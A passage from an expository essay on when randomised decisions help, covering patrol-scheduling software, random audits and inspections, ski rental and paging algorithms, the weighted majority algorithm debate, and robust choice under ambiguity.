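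IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) does a similar job for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on passenger flights. The service began using it on a limited scale in October 2009, for international flights. The problem is much larger than the airport's, and each marshal's flights must fit together in time and end in the marshal's home city. Staff would have had to enter 10,284 payoffs for a week of flights in one test region. IRIS instead calculates the payoffs from features of each flight, so staff only had to enter 114 values.

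Ordóñez and colleagues describe two later systems: GUARDS, for the US Transportation Security Administration, and PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard used to schedule patrols in the port of Boston.

### What the evaluations could measure

Attacks on any one airport are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of how well the patrols work. Jain and colleagues also saw no good way to run a controlled trial at the airport. They would have had to alternate between old and new schedules for six months or more while everything else that affects security stayed the same. Even then, attackers who watched a changing policy might have behaved differently from those who watched a settled one.

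The evaluation relied partly on simulations, one of which compared ARMOR's weighted draw with a uniform one for the dog patrols, using the airport's own payoffs. Six dogs assigned uniformly gave the police an average payoff of −1.47, while three dogs assigned by the weighted draw gave 1.11. For air marshals, with real flight data but invented payoffs, the uniform draw did up to 19 per cent worse. In another simulation, an attacker watched the checkpoints for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. ARMOR's schedules did better against this attacker than either a regular cycle or a uniform draw that never used the same road two days running.

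These results show how much the police would gain if attackers had the payoffs and decision rule assumed in the model, but not whether real attackers do. A weighted draw that is optimal for a set of payoffs can't score worse than a uniform draw under the same payoffs, so only the size of its advantage is informative.

The evidence from the airport is weaker. Officers at checkpoints detected 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR, and they also found more firearms. But Jain and colleagues point out that the number of checkpoints changed over the period. It is also unclear whether more detections mean a safer airport, because a patrol that deterred offenders would eventually catch fewer of them. Senior officers told Congress and the press that the airport had become safer. The programs' continued use mainly shows that the people who use them find them helpful,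 though Jain and colleagues call it perhaps the most conclusive evidence of the programs' merits.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Corruption and drunk driving happen often enough to be counted, so researchers can test more directly whether random inspections reduce them. In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It holds the draws in public, using the same machines as the national money lottery, and broadcasts the results, so mayors can see that nobody singled them out. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spends a week or two examining accounts, visiting building sites and checking that services exist. They send their report to prosecutors and publish it online.

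Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, count 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. The average chance of selection in any one lottery was 1.3 per cent, but the chance over a mayor's four-year term ranged from 8.6 per cent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4 per cent in Rio de Janeiro.

The lotteries selected some municipalities more than once. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities drawn in the same lottery, some of which had been audited before and some of which were facing their first audit. Chance had determined the earlier audits, so any difference in corruption was likely to be their effect. Municipalities with a past audit had 7.9 per cent fewer acts of corruption, such as payments to firms that did not exist. The earlier audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed forms. In a separate comparison,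 an audit raised the chance of a later police crackdown or a conviction of the mayor by about 20 per cent.

In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audit of a neighbour also reduced corruption by about 7.5 per cent. Avis and colleagues conclude that audits work mainly by making mayors more afraid of prosecution, which accounts for 72 per cent of the reduction in their model.

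The attacker in a Stackelberg game knows the probabilities, so he learns nothing from being caught once. These mayors could not know their future risk, because the government held seven lotteries in some years and one in others. They seem to have estimated it from what happened to them and their neighbours. But a municipality that has just been audited is exempt from the next several lotteries, so a mayor who understood this could have stolen more during the exemption.

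Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested how a higher audit probability affects corruption. In May 2009 the audit agency drew 120 municipalities and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual risk of an audit to 25 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent elsewhere. When the auditors arrived, they found signs of corruption in purchases that made up about 8 per cent of the money they examined, compared with 18 per cent in municipalities at normal risk. The sample was small, with 30 high-risk municipalities and 90 others, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 4 to 17 percentage points.

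The higher audit risk did not improve health services. About half of the households in each group said that health workers visited them less often than the rules required. Zamboni and Litschig think audits had more effect on purchasing because an official who rigs a purchase leaves documents behind and can go to prison, while a health worker who stays at home can deny it and at worst loses a job. Similarly, in a security game, randomising patrols or even adding more of them does little to deter an attacker who loses little by being caught.

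The auditors examined only federal transfers, so Zamboni and Litschig can't rule out that officials stole from other funds instead, or waited until the audit risk had passed. A defender who leaves a target off the list can mistake a shift in attacks to that target for a drop in attacks overall.

Every municipality in both Brazilian studies faced a lottery, so the studies show that a modest random risk can deter corruption, but not that equally frequent audits on known dates would deter less. Puerto Rico offers a rough contrast because its municipalities know in advance when they will be audited. Zamboni and Litschig cite a study there that found that audits just before an election reduced corruption by about 67 per cent in the short run, but that the advantage had disappeared by the next round. Predictability may be the reason, but Puerto Rico differs from Brazil in many other ways.

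### Fixed and random inspections compared

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed checkpoints with random ones. The study took place in 2010 and 2011 at 223 police stations in Rajasthan, India, where checks for drunk driving had been almost unknown. Some stations put all their checkpoints on the road where the police chief expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others moved them at random among the three best roads, on random days. A control group had no regular checkpoints.

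During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 17 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent across all the stations with checkpoints. (The paper's abstract attributes these figures to the moving checkpoints alone, but the body gives them for both kinds together.) At stations with moving checkpoints, accidents fell by 35 per cent and deaths by 36 per cent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The difference between moving and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. The researchers counted accidents throughout each station's area, so the figures include accidents caused by drunk drivers who switched to other roads in the area.

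Other results suggest that drivers were learning. At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checks more often, and the nightly number also fell over the weeks. Neither happened at moving checkpoints.

However, the moving checkpoints were both less predictable and spread over more roads. The trial did not test checkpoints that moved between the same three roads in a fixed order, which might have worked just as well, at least until drivers learned the order.

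In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) varied the predictability of inspections more directly. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. In 2015 the researchers arranged for inspectors to visit 39 groups of street markets on a consistent schedule and 44 others on days that changed from week to week. Trained shoppers posed as customers and tried to buy hake. The predictable visits became less effective over time, as vendors learned the schedule and sold their hake on other days or at other markets.

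Vendors also learned how the inspectors searched. Many stopped displaying hake but still sold it from a hiding place. More frequent visits were less effective, apparently because they gave vendors more chances to learn. An unpredictable schedule doesn't prevent vendors from learning what inspectors fail to check.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the payoffs are guesses. Jain and colleagues admit that they would ideally get the attackers' payoffs from the attackers, but have to rely on experts instead. Even if ARMOR's results aren't sensitive to the mix of attacker types, they may still be sensitive to the payoffs.

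Some errors in the defender's estimates do limited damage. Suppose the defender in the two-target game thinks that an attack on B when it is unguarded loses 4, when it really loses 6. If the defender guards A with probability 5/7, the attacker goes to B and the expected loss is 4.29. This is more than the 3.75 the defender could have achieved with the right number, but less than the 6 lost by always guarding A.

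Errors about what the attacker wants can be more serious. Suppose an attack on B still costs the defender 4, but experts believe the attacker values it at only 1. The defender can then guard A with a probability just under 10/11. If the experts are right, the attacker will still choose A, and the expected loss is about 0.91. But if the attacker values B at 4, as the defender does, the attacker will choose B and the expected loss is about 3.64.

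A defender who doesn't trust such guesses can ignore the attacker's preferences and minimise the worst-case expected loss. Guarding A with probability 5/7 makes the expected loss 20/7 wherever the attacker goes. ARMOR gives up this guarantee to get a better result if its estimates of the attackers' payoffs are right.

The same guarantee answers much of the objection that attackers may not watch the patrols or reason as the model assumes. An attacker who hasn't studied the patrols, or has misunderstood them, does no more damage on average than one who understands them perfectly. But if attackers always go for A out of habit, a patrol that always guards A will stop every attack, while the draw stops only five out of seven. Jain and colleagues report that ARMOR's methods performed well in laboratory games against human players, but that the players' responses had patterns a defender might have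 exploited further.

The Rajasthan trial suggests that the best policy can depend on what people believe. Banerjee and colleagues used their results to simulate other campaigns. Drivers had little idea what the police were doing, and the best simulated campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were checking every road. If drivers had understood the strategy from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90 per cent of the checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road.

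Randomising can also spread a small force too thinly. Suppose hake vendors stop selling at a market only if the chance of an inspection there is at least 0.4, and inspectors can visit two markets with chances that total at most 0.6. If the inspectors divide their time equally, each market has a 0.3 chance of inspection and vendors keep selling at both, whereas concentrating on one market stops sales there. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove more generally that, in the long run, unpredictable visits are best when inspectors can deter sales everywhere, and concentrating on one market is better when they can't. This doesn't happen in the two-target game, because its single attacker always strikes somewhere.

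At the other extreme, a defender with enough patrols to guard every target has no need to randomise. According to Zamboni and Litschig, the share of spending lost was 8 percentage points lower in Indonesian villages that knew their road projects would be audited than in villages with a 4 per cent risk of an audit. The auditors had no reason to keep their choice of villages secret in the first group, since they were going to audit every village in it.

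Between these extremes, the benefit of a draw usually shrinks as the number of patrols grows. With targets worth 10, 4 and 1 and a single patrol, the best draw reduces the expected loss from 4 to 2.86. With two patrols, the defender can guard the two most valuable targets every day and lose at most 1. The best draw reduces this only to 0.74, and a defender might reasonably decide that a reduction of 0.26 doesn't justify changing the schedule every day.

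## Randomising when the sequence of future costs is unknown

A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last has to decide each morning whether to rent skis again or buy a pair. Unlike a patrol facing an attacker, the skier has no opponent, but may have no idea how likely each length of season is. Many computer programs likewise have to act before their users' next requests are known. Competitive analysis, a branch of computer science, evaluates rules for such problems by how well they do in the worst possible future.

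The competitive ratio of a rule is the largest ratio, over all possible futures, of its cost to the cost of the best plan made with full foresight. A rule with a ratio of 1.5 never costs more than 1.5 times as much as that plan. For a randomised rule, the ratio uses the expected cost. The adversary is oblivious because the future doesn't depend on the random draws. The figures of 1.366 and 1.315 for the explorer on the ring of roads were competitive ratios.

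### Ski rental

Suppose renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 2. A skier who knew the length of the season in advance would pay 1 if it lasted one day and 2 if it lasted longer. The table shows each rule's cost as a multiple of that amount.

| Rule | One-day season | Two-day season | Three days or more | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rent once, then buy | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
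| Rent twice, then buy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Never buy | 1 | 1 | 1.5 or more | no limit |
| Buy at once with probability 1/3, otherwise on day two | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The best fixed rule is to rent once and then buy. For the randomised rule, suppose the skier buys at once with probability *p*, and otherwise rents on the first day and buys on the second if the season continues. The expected cost is 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* if the season lasts one day, and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p* if it lasts longer. With foresight, the skier would pay 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the ratios are 1 + *p* and (3 − *p*)/2. The larger ratio is smallest when the two are equal, at *p* = 1/3, where both are 4/3. This is an average over the draws, and a skier who buys at once still pays twice the cost with foresight if the season lasts one day.

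A Bayesian skier would choose the option with the lower expected cost instead of randomising. If the season will end after one day with probability *q* and otherwise last all winter, buying at once costs 2 and renting first costs 3 − 2*q* on average, so the skier should buy at once if *q* is below 1/2 and rent first if it is above. With *q* = 0.9, renting first has an expected cost of 1.2, compared with about 1.47 for the randomised rule. A skier who randomises pays the difference for a guarantee that doesn't depend on *q*.

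If skis cost as much as *B* days' rent, the best fixed rule is to rent for *B* − 1 days and buy on day *B*. In the worst case the season then ends, and the skier has paid 2*B* − 1 instead of *B*. The ratio is 2 − 1/*B*, which, as *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) notes, no other fixed rule can beat. The best randomised rule has a ratio of

1 / (1 − (1 − 1/*B*)^*B*),

a formula that appears in *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (2020). With *B* = 10, the ratios are 1.9 for the fixed rule and 1.54 for the randomised one. As *B* grows, they approach 2 and *e*/(*e* − 1), which is about 1.58.

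Under the randomised rule, the skier's probability of buying rises each day. For *B* = 10, *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) gives a probability of 0.06 on the first day, rising to 0.15 on the tenth. Each extra day of the season, up to day *B*, adds 1 to the cost with foresight, so it must add *c* to the skier's expected cost to keep the ratio at a constant *c*. The amount it adds is *B* times the probability of buying on that day, plus the probability of renting on that day. The probability of renting falls over time because the skier is increasingly likely to have bought already, so the probability of buying must rise to compensate.

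Even partial knowledge of the future improves these guarantees. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* includes a rule for a skier who knows only the mean length of the season. If the mean is half of *B* and *B* is large, the ratio falls from 1.58 to about 1.35. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (2026) adds random signals to the problem. The best fixed rule then has a ratio of about 1.478, and the best randomised rule about 1.438. Randomising removes only about 8 per cent of the extra cost of not knowing the future in that version, compared with 42 per cent in the ordinary problem with expensive skis.

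### Paging

A computer keeps some of its data in a fast memory with room for *k* blocks, called pages, and the rest in a slower memory. When a program requests a page that isn't in the fast memory, the computer has to fetch it and throw out another page to make room. This is a page fault, and the paging problem is to choose which pages to throw out to keep faults to a minimum.

No fixed rule can have a competitive ratio below *k*. Suppose there are *k* + 1 pages, so exactly one is always missing from the fast memory. Anyone who knows the rule can work out which page is missing and request it, so some sequence makes the rule fault on every request. If the computer knew the sequence in advance, it could throw out the page whose next request is furthest away, and it would then fault at most once in every *k* requests. Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan proved this limit and showed that two common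 rules reach it, one of which throws out the least recently used page.

*Competitive Paging Algorithms* describes a randomised rule, the marking algorithm, that does far better. The computer marks each page when a program requests it. When it needs room, it throws out an unmarked page chosen at random. When a request would bring the number of marked pages to *k* + 1, the computer erases every mark except the newest and starts a new phase.

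With *k* + 1 pages, the first request of a phase is always a fault. The page that the computer throws out is equally likely to be any of the *k* others. The next request for an unmarked page is therefore a fault with probability 1/*k*, the one after that with probability 1/(*k* − 1), and so on down to 1/2. The expected number of faults in the phase is

*H*ₖ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*,

the *k*th harmonic number, which grows about as slowly as the natural logarithm of *k*. A computer with foresight would fault once per phase, so the ratio is *H*ₖ. When there are more pages, *Competitive Paging Algorithms* proves that the marking algorithm's ratio is at most 2*H*ₖ. Lyle McGeoch and Sleator later found a more complicated algorithm that achieves *H*ₖ however many pages there are.

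For a fast memory of 100 pages, the best possible ratio is 100 for a fixed rule and 5.19 for a randomised one. The marking algorithm guarantees 10.4. These figures exaggerate the practical difference. Engineers believe that throwing out the least recently used page works well on real programs, which rarely request exactly the page that is missing.

A designer can plan for both the worst case and the usual one. *Competitive Paging Algorithms* shows how to combine two paging rules into one that never has more than twice as many faults as either, apart from a fixed number of extra faults. Combining the least-recently-used rule with McGeoch and Sleator's algorithm would lower the worst-case ratio from 100 to at most 10.4, and on ordinary programs would cause at most twice as many faults as the least-recently-used rule alone.

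### Yao's principle

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, found a way to prove that no randomised rule can beat a certain ratio, without checking every possible set of probabilities. The analyst chooses a probability distribution over futures and finds the fixed rule with the lowest average ratio, *c*. A randomised rule cannot average below *c* over those futures, because its average is a weighted average of the fixed rules' results. Since its average is at least *c*, its expected ratio must be at least *c* in at least one of those futures. So no randomised rule has a competitive ratio below *c*.

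For skis that cost two days' rent, suppose the season lasts one day with probability 1/3 and three days with probability 2/3. Buying at once has an average ratio of 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3. Renting once and then buying averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 4/3, and so does never buying. Renting twice and then buying averages 5/3. Every fixed rule therefore averages at least 4/3, and so does any random mix of fixed rules, so no rule has a lower worst-case ratio than the randomised rule in the last row of the table.

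The same method gives the limit for paging if we compare average numbers of faults instead of average ratios. Suppose there are 101 pages, the fast memory holds 100, and each request is for a page chosen uniformly at random. Under any rule that doesn't use foresight, each request is a fault with probability 1/101. A computer with foresight faults only once per phase. A phase lasts until the program has requested all 101 pages, which takes an average of 101 × *H*₁₀₀, or about 524, requests. In that time a computer without foresight faults 5.19 times on average, so no randomised rule can have a ratio below 5.19.

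Yao's argument begins with the linearity proof from Bayesian decision theory. Even Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who defends randomising, accepts that proof. Competitive analysis and the Bayesian view are therefore mathematically consistent, but they differ over whether to assume probabilities for the sequence of future costs.

### Learning from advisers

Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, describes a forecaster who must predict each day whether it will rain. Each of *n* advisers says yes or no, and the forecaster knows nothing about how good they are. The forecaster can follow a rule that guarantees doing not much worse than whichever adviser turns out to be the best. No rule can guarantee that most of the forecasts will be right, because all the advisers might be useless.

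Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth analysed a method for this in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, and Yudkowsky later gave his post about it the same title. In the simplest version, every adviser starts with a weight of 1. Each day the forecaster adds up the weights of the advisers backing each prediction, makes the prediction with the larger total, and then halves the weight of every adviser who was wrong.

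Suppose the forecaster has made *M* mistakes and the best adviser has made *m*. Each time the forecaster is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving it removes at least a quarter of the total, so the total is now at most *n*(3/4)^*M*. The best adviser alone still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, and the total can't be less than that. Therefore (1/2)^*m* ≤ *n*(3/4)^*M*, which gives

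*M* ≤ 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*).

In the randomised version, the forecaster says yes with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind yes, and adjusts the weights as before. If a share *F* of the weight is on the wrong side, the forecaster is wrong with probability *F*, and the total weight falls by a factor of 1 − *F*/2. The chance of a mistake is now in proportion to how much the forecaster learns from the day. Adding up over all the days gives a bound on the expected number of mistakes:

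*M* ≤ 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*.

With 16 advisers, the best of whom is wrong 20 times, the fixed version makes at most 57 mistakes, while the randomised version makes at most 33.3 on average. Blum explains that randomising "dilutes the worst case". The worst case for the fixed version is a day when advisers holding slightly more than half of the weight are wrong. The fixed version is then certain to make a mistake, but the randomised version makes one only about half the time.

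A milder penalty improves both bounds when *m* is large. If the forecaster multiplies the weights of mistaken advisers by 3/4 instead of 1/2, the randomised bound becomes 1.15*m* + 4 ln *n*. As the penalty gets milder, the multiplier on *m* approaches 1 for the randomised version and 2 for the fixed one.

The coin is necessary here only because the forecaster has to say either yes or no. Littlestone and Warmuth also consider a forecaster who can give any number between 0 and 1 and whose loss is the distance between that number and the truth. This forecaster gets the same bound as the randomised version, without any randomness, by always giving the weighted average of the advice. Similarly, an investor with several advisers can divide the money among them instead of picking one at random.

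### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky accepts the algebra but thinks the randomised version looks better only because of how the proofs define the worst case. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, he argues that the proofs let the environment predict everything about the forecaster except the coin. He imagines copying a string of random bits, then giving one copy to the forecaster and the other to an adversary who picks the weather. The forecasts are as random as before, but the better bound no longer holds, so the coin can't have given the forecaster any insight into the weather.

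That is correct, and it corresponds to the bottom row of the trap game's table, where the adversary sees the draw before placing the trap. Littlestone and Warmuth state that their bound requires each day's outcome to be independent of that day's coin toss, though it may depend on earlier tosses. Real weather meets this condition, but Yudkowsky asks why anyone should plan for weather that responds to a forecaster's fixed rule, since real weather responds to neither the rule nor the coin.

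He also objects that a smaller upper bound doesn't show that a method is better. If one proof shows that a method makes at most 1,000 mistakes and another shows that a second method makes at most 100, both might actually make 8. This is a fair warning about comparing 2.41 with 1.39, but Littlestone and Warmuth also prove lower bounds. For every fixed rule, there is a sequence on which it makes more than 2*m* mistakes. In an example from a lecture by shelat (2016), which works like the repeated trap game with two actions, the rule is wrong every day, while one of two opposed advisers is wrong on at most half of the days. No fixed rule can match the guarantee Blum gives for a randomised version, whose expected number of mistakes is at most *m* + ln *n* plus a term that grows only as fast as the square root of *m* ln *n*.

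The fixed and randomised bounds are comparable because both hold for the worst sequence of weather, and the randomised bound averages only over the forecaster's own coin tosses. Some people who commented on the post suspected a different error, that it compared a worst case with an average. Littlestone and Warmuth also give a formula that limits the effect of unlucky tosses. It implies that, in the example with 16 advisers, the randomised version has at most a 0.24 per cent chance of making more than 57 mistakes, if the forecaster tosses a new coin each day and the weather doesn't depend on the tosses.

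Yudkowsky therefore predicts, with good reason, that the fixed version will do better on most real problems, as long as some advisers are better than chance. Suppose 101 advisers are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another. On the first day, the majority is right with probability 0.98 and the randomised version with probability 0.6. The randomised version makes the same mistake as the people who guessed blue for only 70 per cent of the cards. One commenter ran a few simulations with independent advisers and found that the randomised version did worse on average, and that both versions did much better than their bounds. This was only a small, informal test on the kind of data that favours the fixed version.

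### Replies to Yudkowsky

Aaronson agrees that computer scientists assume a hostile environment, but says they do so because they don't know the probabilities of the inputs, not because they think the environment is hostile. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, he gives the example of a string of bits, a quarter of which are 1s. The 1s are either all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. For a string of 1,000 bits, any fixed order of checking needs at least 251 checks on some strings, because the first 250 bits checked might all be 0s. For every such string, someone who checks positions at random finds a 1 after four checks on average.

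If the string were random, a sensible fixed order would also find a 1 after about four checks. One commenter took this to mean that Aaronson was comparing a worst case with an average. But the fixed order's average depends on how likely each string is, which the person checking may not know, while the random method's average depends only on random numbers they generate.

Similarly, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* contrasts Bayesian methods, which do well if the data come from the distribution described by their prior, with learning from advisers, whose guarantee holds for any data, even data chosen by an adversary. That guarantee is useful only if at least one adviser is good.

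A fixed rule can do badly even when no adversary chooses the sequence. Suppose one adviser always predicts rain, another always predicts a dry day, and the weather alternates between dry and wet, starting with a dry day. Blum's fixed version predicts rain when the weights are equal, so it is wrong on the first day and halves the weight of the adviser who predicted rain. It then predicts that the second day will be dry, is wrong again, and halves the other adviser's weight, which makes the weights equal again. After 100 days the fixed version has made 100 mistakes and each adviser has made 50. The randomised version is wrong with probability 1/2 on dry days and 2/3 on wet ones, so it makes about 58 mistakes on average.

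Commenters on Yudkowsky's post point out that this kind of bad luck may be fairly common, because simple rules tend to have simple worst cases. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, picks one item from a list, splits the rest into those that come before it and those that come after it, then does the same with each part. If it always picks the first item, its worst case is a list already in order, which is one of the lists a program is most likely to receive. Sorting such a list of 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons. If it picks at random each time, it takes about 11,000 on average for any list of 1,000 different items.

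Yudkowsky replies that an environment with a pattern that defeats the rule probably has enough structure to be worth exploiting. In the weather example, the forecaster could add a third adviser who always predicts a change from the day before. If that adviser also gets the first day right, the fixed version will make at most three mistakes, which is far better than tossing a coin. Extra advisers also weaken the guarantee only slightly. Even with a billion of them, the term 2 ln *n* in the randomised bound is only about 41.

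The difficulty is that somebody has to think of the pattern first, and the forecaster has to work out what every adviser would say each day. Yudkowsky says programmers should work from the probability distribution of the inputs once they know it. Aaronson replies that knowing it is an "enormous" condition, since programmers usually have only a vague idea of what a typical input looks like.

Yudkowsky shows that randomising adds no information and usually reduces accuracy when the advisers are good and the weather doesn't follow a pattern that defeats the fixed rule. His opponents show that randomising provides a guarantee no fixed rule can, which matters even when nobody is hostile. A forecaster can use both ideas by adding an adviser for every plausible pattern and randomising in case the real pattern is one that nobody thought of. Randomising sacrifices less accuracy as the weights become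 more lopsided. When 95 per cent of the weight is on the right side, the fixed version is certain to be right and the randomised version is right 95 per cent of the time.

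## Hedging when the probabilities are unknown

A health agency facing a new epidemic may have to choose a treatment once, with no record of past mistakes to learn from. It can maximise expected utility if it trusts its estimate of how likely each treatment is to work, but often it has no such estimate. Decision theorists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity". Robust decision theory looks for choices that turn out tolerably well whatever the true probabilities are, and some of those choices are random.

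### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Another holds 50 of each. A person bets on a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colours match. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn. But for both red and black, they would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one.

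No set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn must think red has a probability below 1/2 in the unknown one. If they also prefer to bet on black from the known urn, they must think the same of black, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. Ellsberg believed many reasonable people would keep these preferences after thinking them over.

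Howard Raiffa, who defended Savage's theory, replied the same year that anyone offered the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to choose the colour. If a share *r* of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

½*r* + ½(1 − *r*) = ½,

whatever *r* is. The coin makes the unknown urn as good as the known one, so nobody should pay to avoid it. Ellsberg's own questions left no room for the coin, because each of them named the colour. He accepted in a footnote that people who could choose the colour might toss a coin, and that this might change their answers.

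Raiffa's coin also gives people who reject Savage's theory a reason to randomise. If they bet on red, their chance of winning could be as low as 0, and the coin raises this worst case to 1/2.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the two best-known rules for choosing without probabilities. Write *w*(*a*, *s*) for the welfare that action *a* produces in state *s*. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

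maximise over *a*: minₛ *w*(*a*, *s*).

This is the same as minimising worst-case expected cost. Under the minimax regret rule, the agent first works out how far each action falls short of the best action for each state, and then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest:

minimise over *a*: maxₛ [max_*d* *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*a*, *s*)].

The shortfall is the agent's regret, which has nothing to do with how the agent feels.

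Sometimes the two rules agree. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, that has infected a whole community. One of two treatments cures it and the other does nothing, but nobody knows which is which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everyone may die, but if it gives each treatment to half the community, exactly half will survive. Both rules recommend this division, though Manski thinks one could reasonably argue for either policy.

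The agency could instead toss one coin to choose a single treatment for everybody. The expected number of survivors would be the same, but either everyone would live or everyone would die. Dividing the community makes the number of survivors certain, an option that a single patient doesn't have. If people fall ill in two waves, dividing the first wave also shows which treatment to give the second.

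### Dividing patients between an old treatment and a new one

The two rules lead to different choices when one treatment has a known effect. Suppose an established treatment, A, saves 60 of every 100 patients, while a new treatment, B, saves somewhere between 40 and 90.

| Policy for 100 patients | Survivors if B saves 40% | Survivors if B saves 90% | Fewest survivors | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
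| Everyone gets A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Everyone gets B | 40 | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 get B, 40 get A | 48 | 78 | 48 | 12 |

A maximin agency gives everyone A rather than dividing the patients, because the same state is the worst one however many of them get B. In the urn and x-pox examples, dividing or randomising improved the worst case because each option failed in a different state. The agency would choose A even if B might save 99 per cent of patients, which many people consider too cautious.

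An agency that minimises maximum regret gives B to 60 patients. If B turns out to be poor, those 60 patients each lose a 0.2 chance of survival, which amounts to 12 lives. If B turns out to be excellent, the 40 who got A each lose a 0.3 chance, which is also 12 lives. Giving B to more or fewer patients would make one of these losses larger.

In general, let *x* be the most by which B might beat A, and *y* the most by which A might beat B. The agency should give B to a fraction *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the patients, which makes its maximum regret *xy*/(*x* + *y*). As *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) points out, this fraction is strictly between 0 and 1 when either action might be better. If the agency has to treat everyone alike, its maximum regret is the smaller of *x* and *y*. Dividing the patients can therefore at most halve the maximum regret, which happens only when *x*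 and *y* are equal, and it helps very little when one is much larger than the other.

A law or social norm may forbid the division. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that planners often have to respect "equal treatment of equals". If a lottery assigns the treatments, all patients have the same chance of getting B, but some patients in the same condition still get different treatments. In the example, banning the division would raise the maximum regret from 12 lives to 20.

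Minimax regret also has the awkward feature that an option the agency would never use can change its choice. Suppose researchers offer a third treatment, C, which saves 80 per cent of patients if B is poor and nobody if B is excellent. The best possible result when B is poor is now 80 survivors instead of 60, so giving patients B leads to more regret in that case. The agency should now give B to 20 patients instead of 60, A to 80 and C to none. Under maximin or expected utility, adding an unused option can't change the choice in this way.

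### Using an estimate

Agencies usually have some data. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, consider a policymaker who has estimated a policy's effect with standard error *σ*. The effect on the people the policy is meant for may differ from the effect in the study by up to *k*, perhaps because the study was done elsewhere. If *k* is no more than √(π/2) (about 1.25) times *σ*, the policymaker minimises maximum regret by adopting the policy whenever the estimate is positive. If *k* is larger, the policymaker has to randomise when the estimate is close to zero.

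No coin is necessary in the first case because sampling error already makes the decision unpredictable, even to an adversary who knows the rule. When *σ* is large, the study could easily have come out the other way. For larger values of *k*, *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives a rule equivalent to adding artificial noise to the estimate until the total standard error is about 0.8*k*, and then adopting the policy if the result is positive.

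Qiu and Stoye use their method to consider whether the Colombian government should raise the test score that students needed to qualify for a university subsidy. In one of nine versions of the problem, raising the score by 38 points has an estimated effect of −$6,359 per student, with a *k* of $12,237. The true effect could be anything from a loss of $18,596 to a gain of $5,878, and the recommendation is to raise the score with probability 0.24. The formula for two treatments gives the same answer, since 5,878/(5,878 + 18,596) = 0.24. In five of the nine versions, the recommendation is to leave the score unchanged.

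These probabilities depend heavily on *k*, which comes from an assumption about how quickly the benefit of a subsidy changes with a student's ability. Qiu and Stoye admit that the values they tried were ad hoc. They also call it "maybe controversial" that minimax regret can require a government to decide by lottery.

### Measures of risk that reward a draw

Businesses often judge a decision by a risk measure, a single number that reflects how bad and how likely the possible results are. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, asked which risk measures can make a random decision better than every fixed one. They assumed that nobody is trying to outwit the decision-maker, and that the decision-maker has enough time and computing power to find the best fixed decision.

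When the probabilities are known, either of two conditions is enough to make a draw useless. One is that the risk measure and the set of options are both convex. The set is convex if any blend of two options is also an option. An investor's options are convex because she can split her money between funds in any proportion, but a firm's options aren't if it has to build its factory in a single town. The measure is convex if a blend is never riskier than the weighted average of the risks of its parts. A blend is then always at least as good as a draw with the same weights. Suppose two funds each have an independent 1/2 chance of losing everything. An investor who tosses a coin to pick one is ruined with probability 1/2, while one who divides her money equally is ruined with probability 1/4.

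The other condition, mixture-quasiconcavity, works even when the options can't be blended. Let *F* and *G* be the probability distributions of the results of two options, and let *ρ* be the risk measure, with lower values being better. If the agent draws the first option with probability *θ*, the results have the distribution *θF* + (1 − *θ*)*G*. The measure is mixture-quasiconcave if, for all such options,

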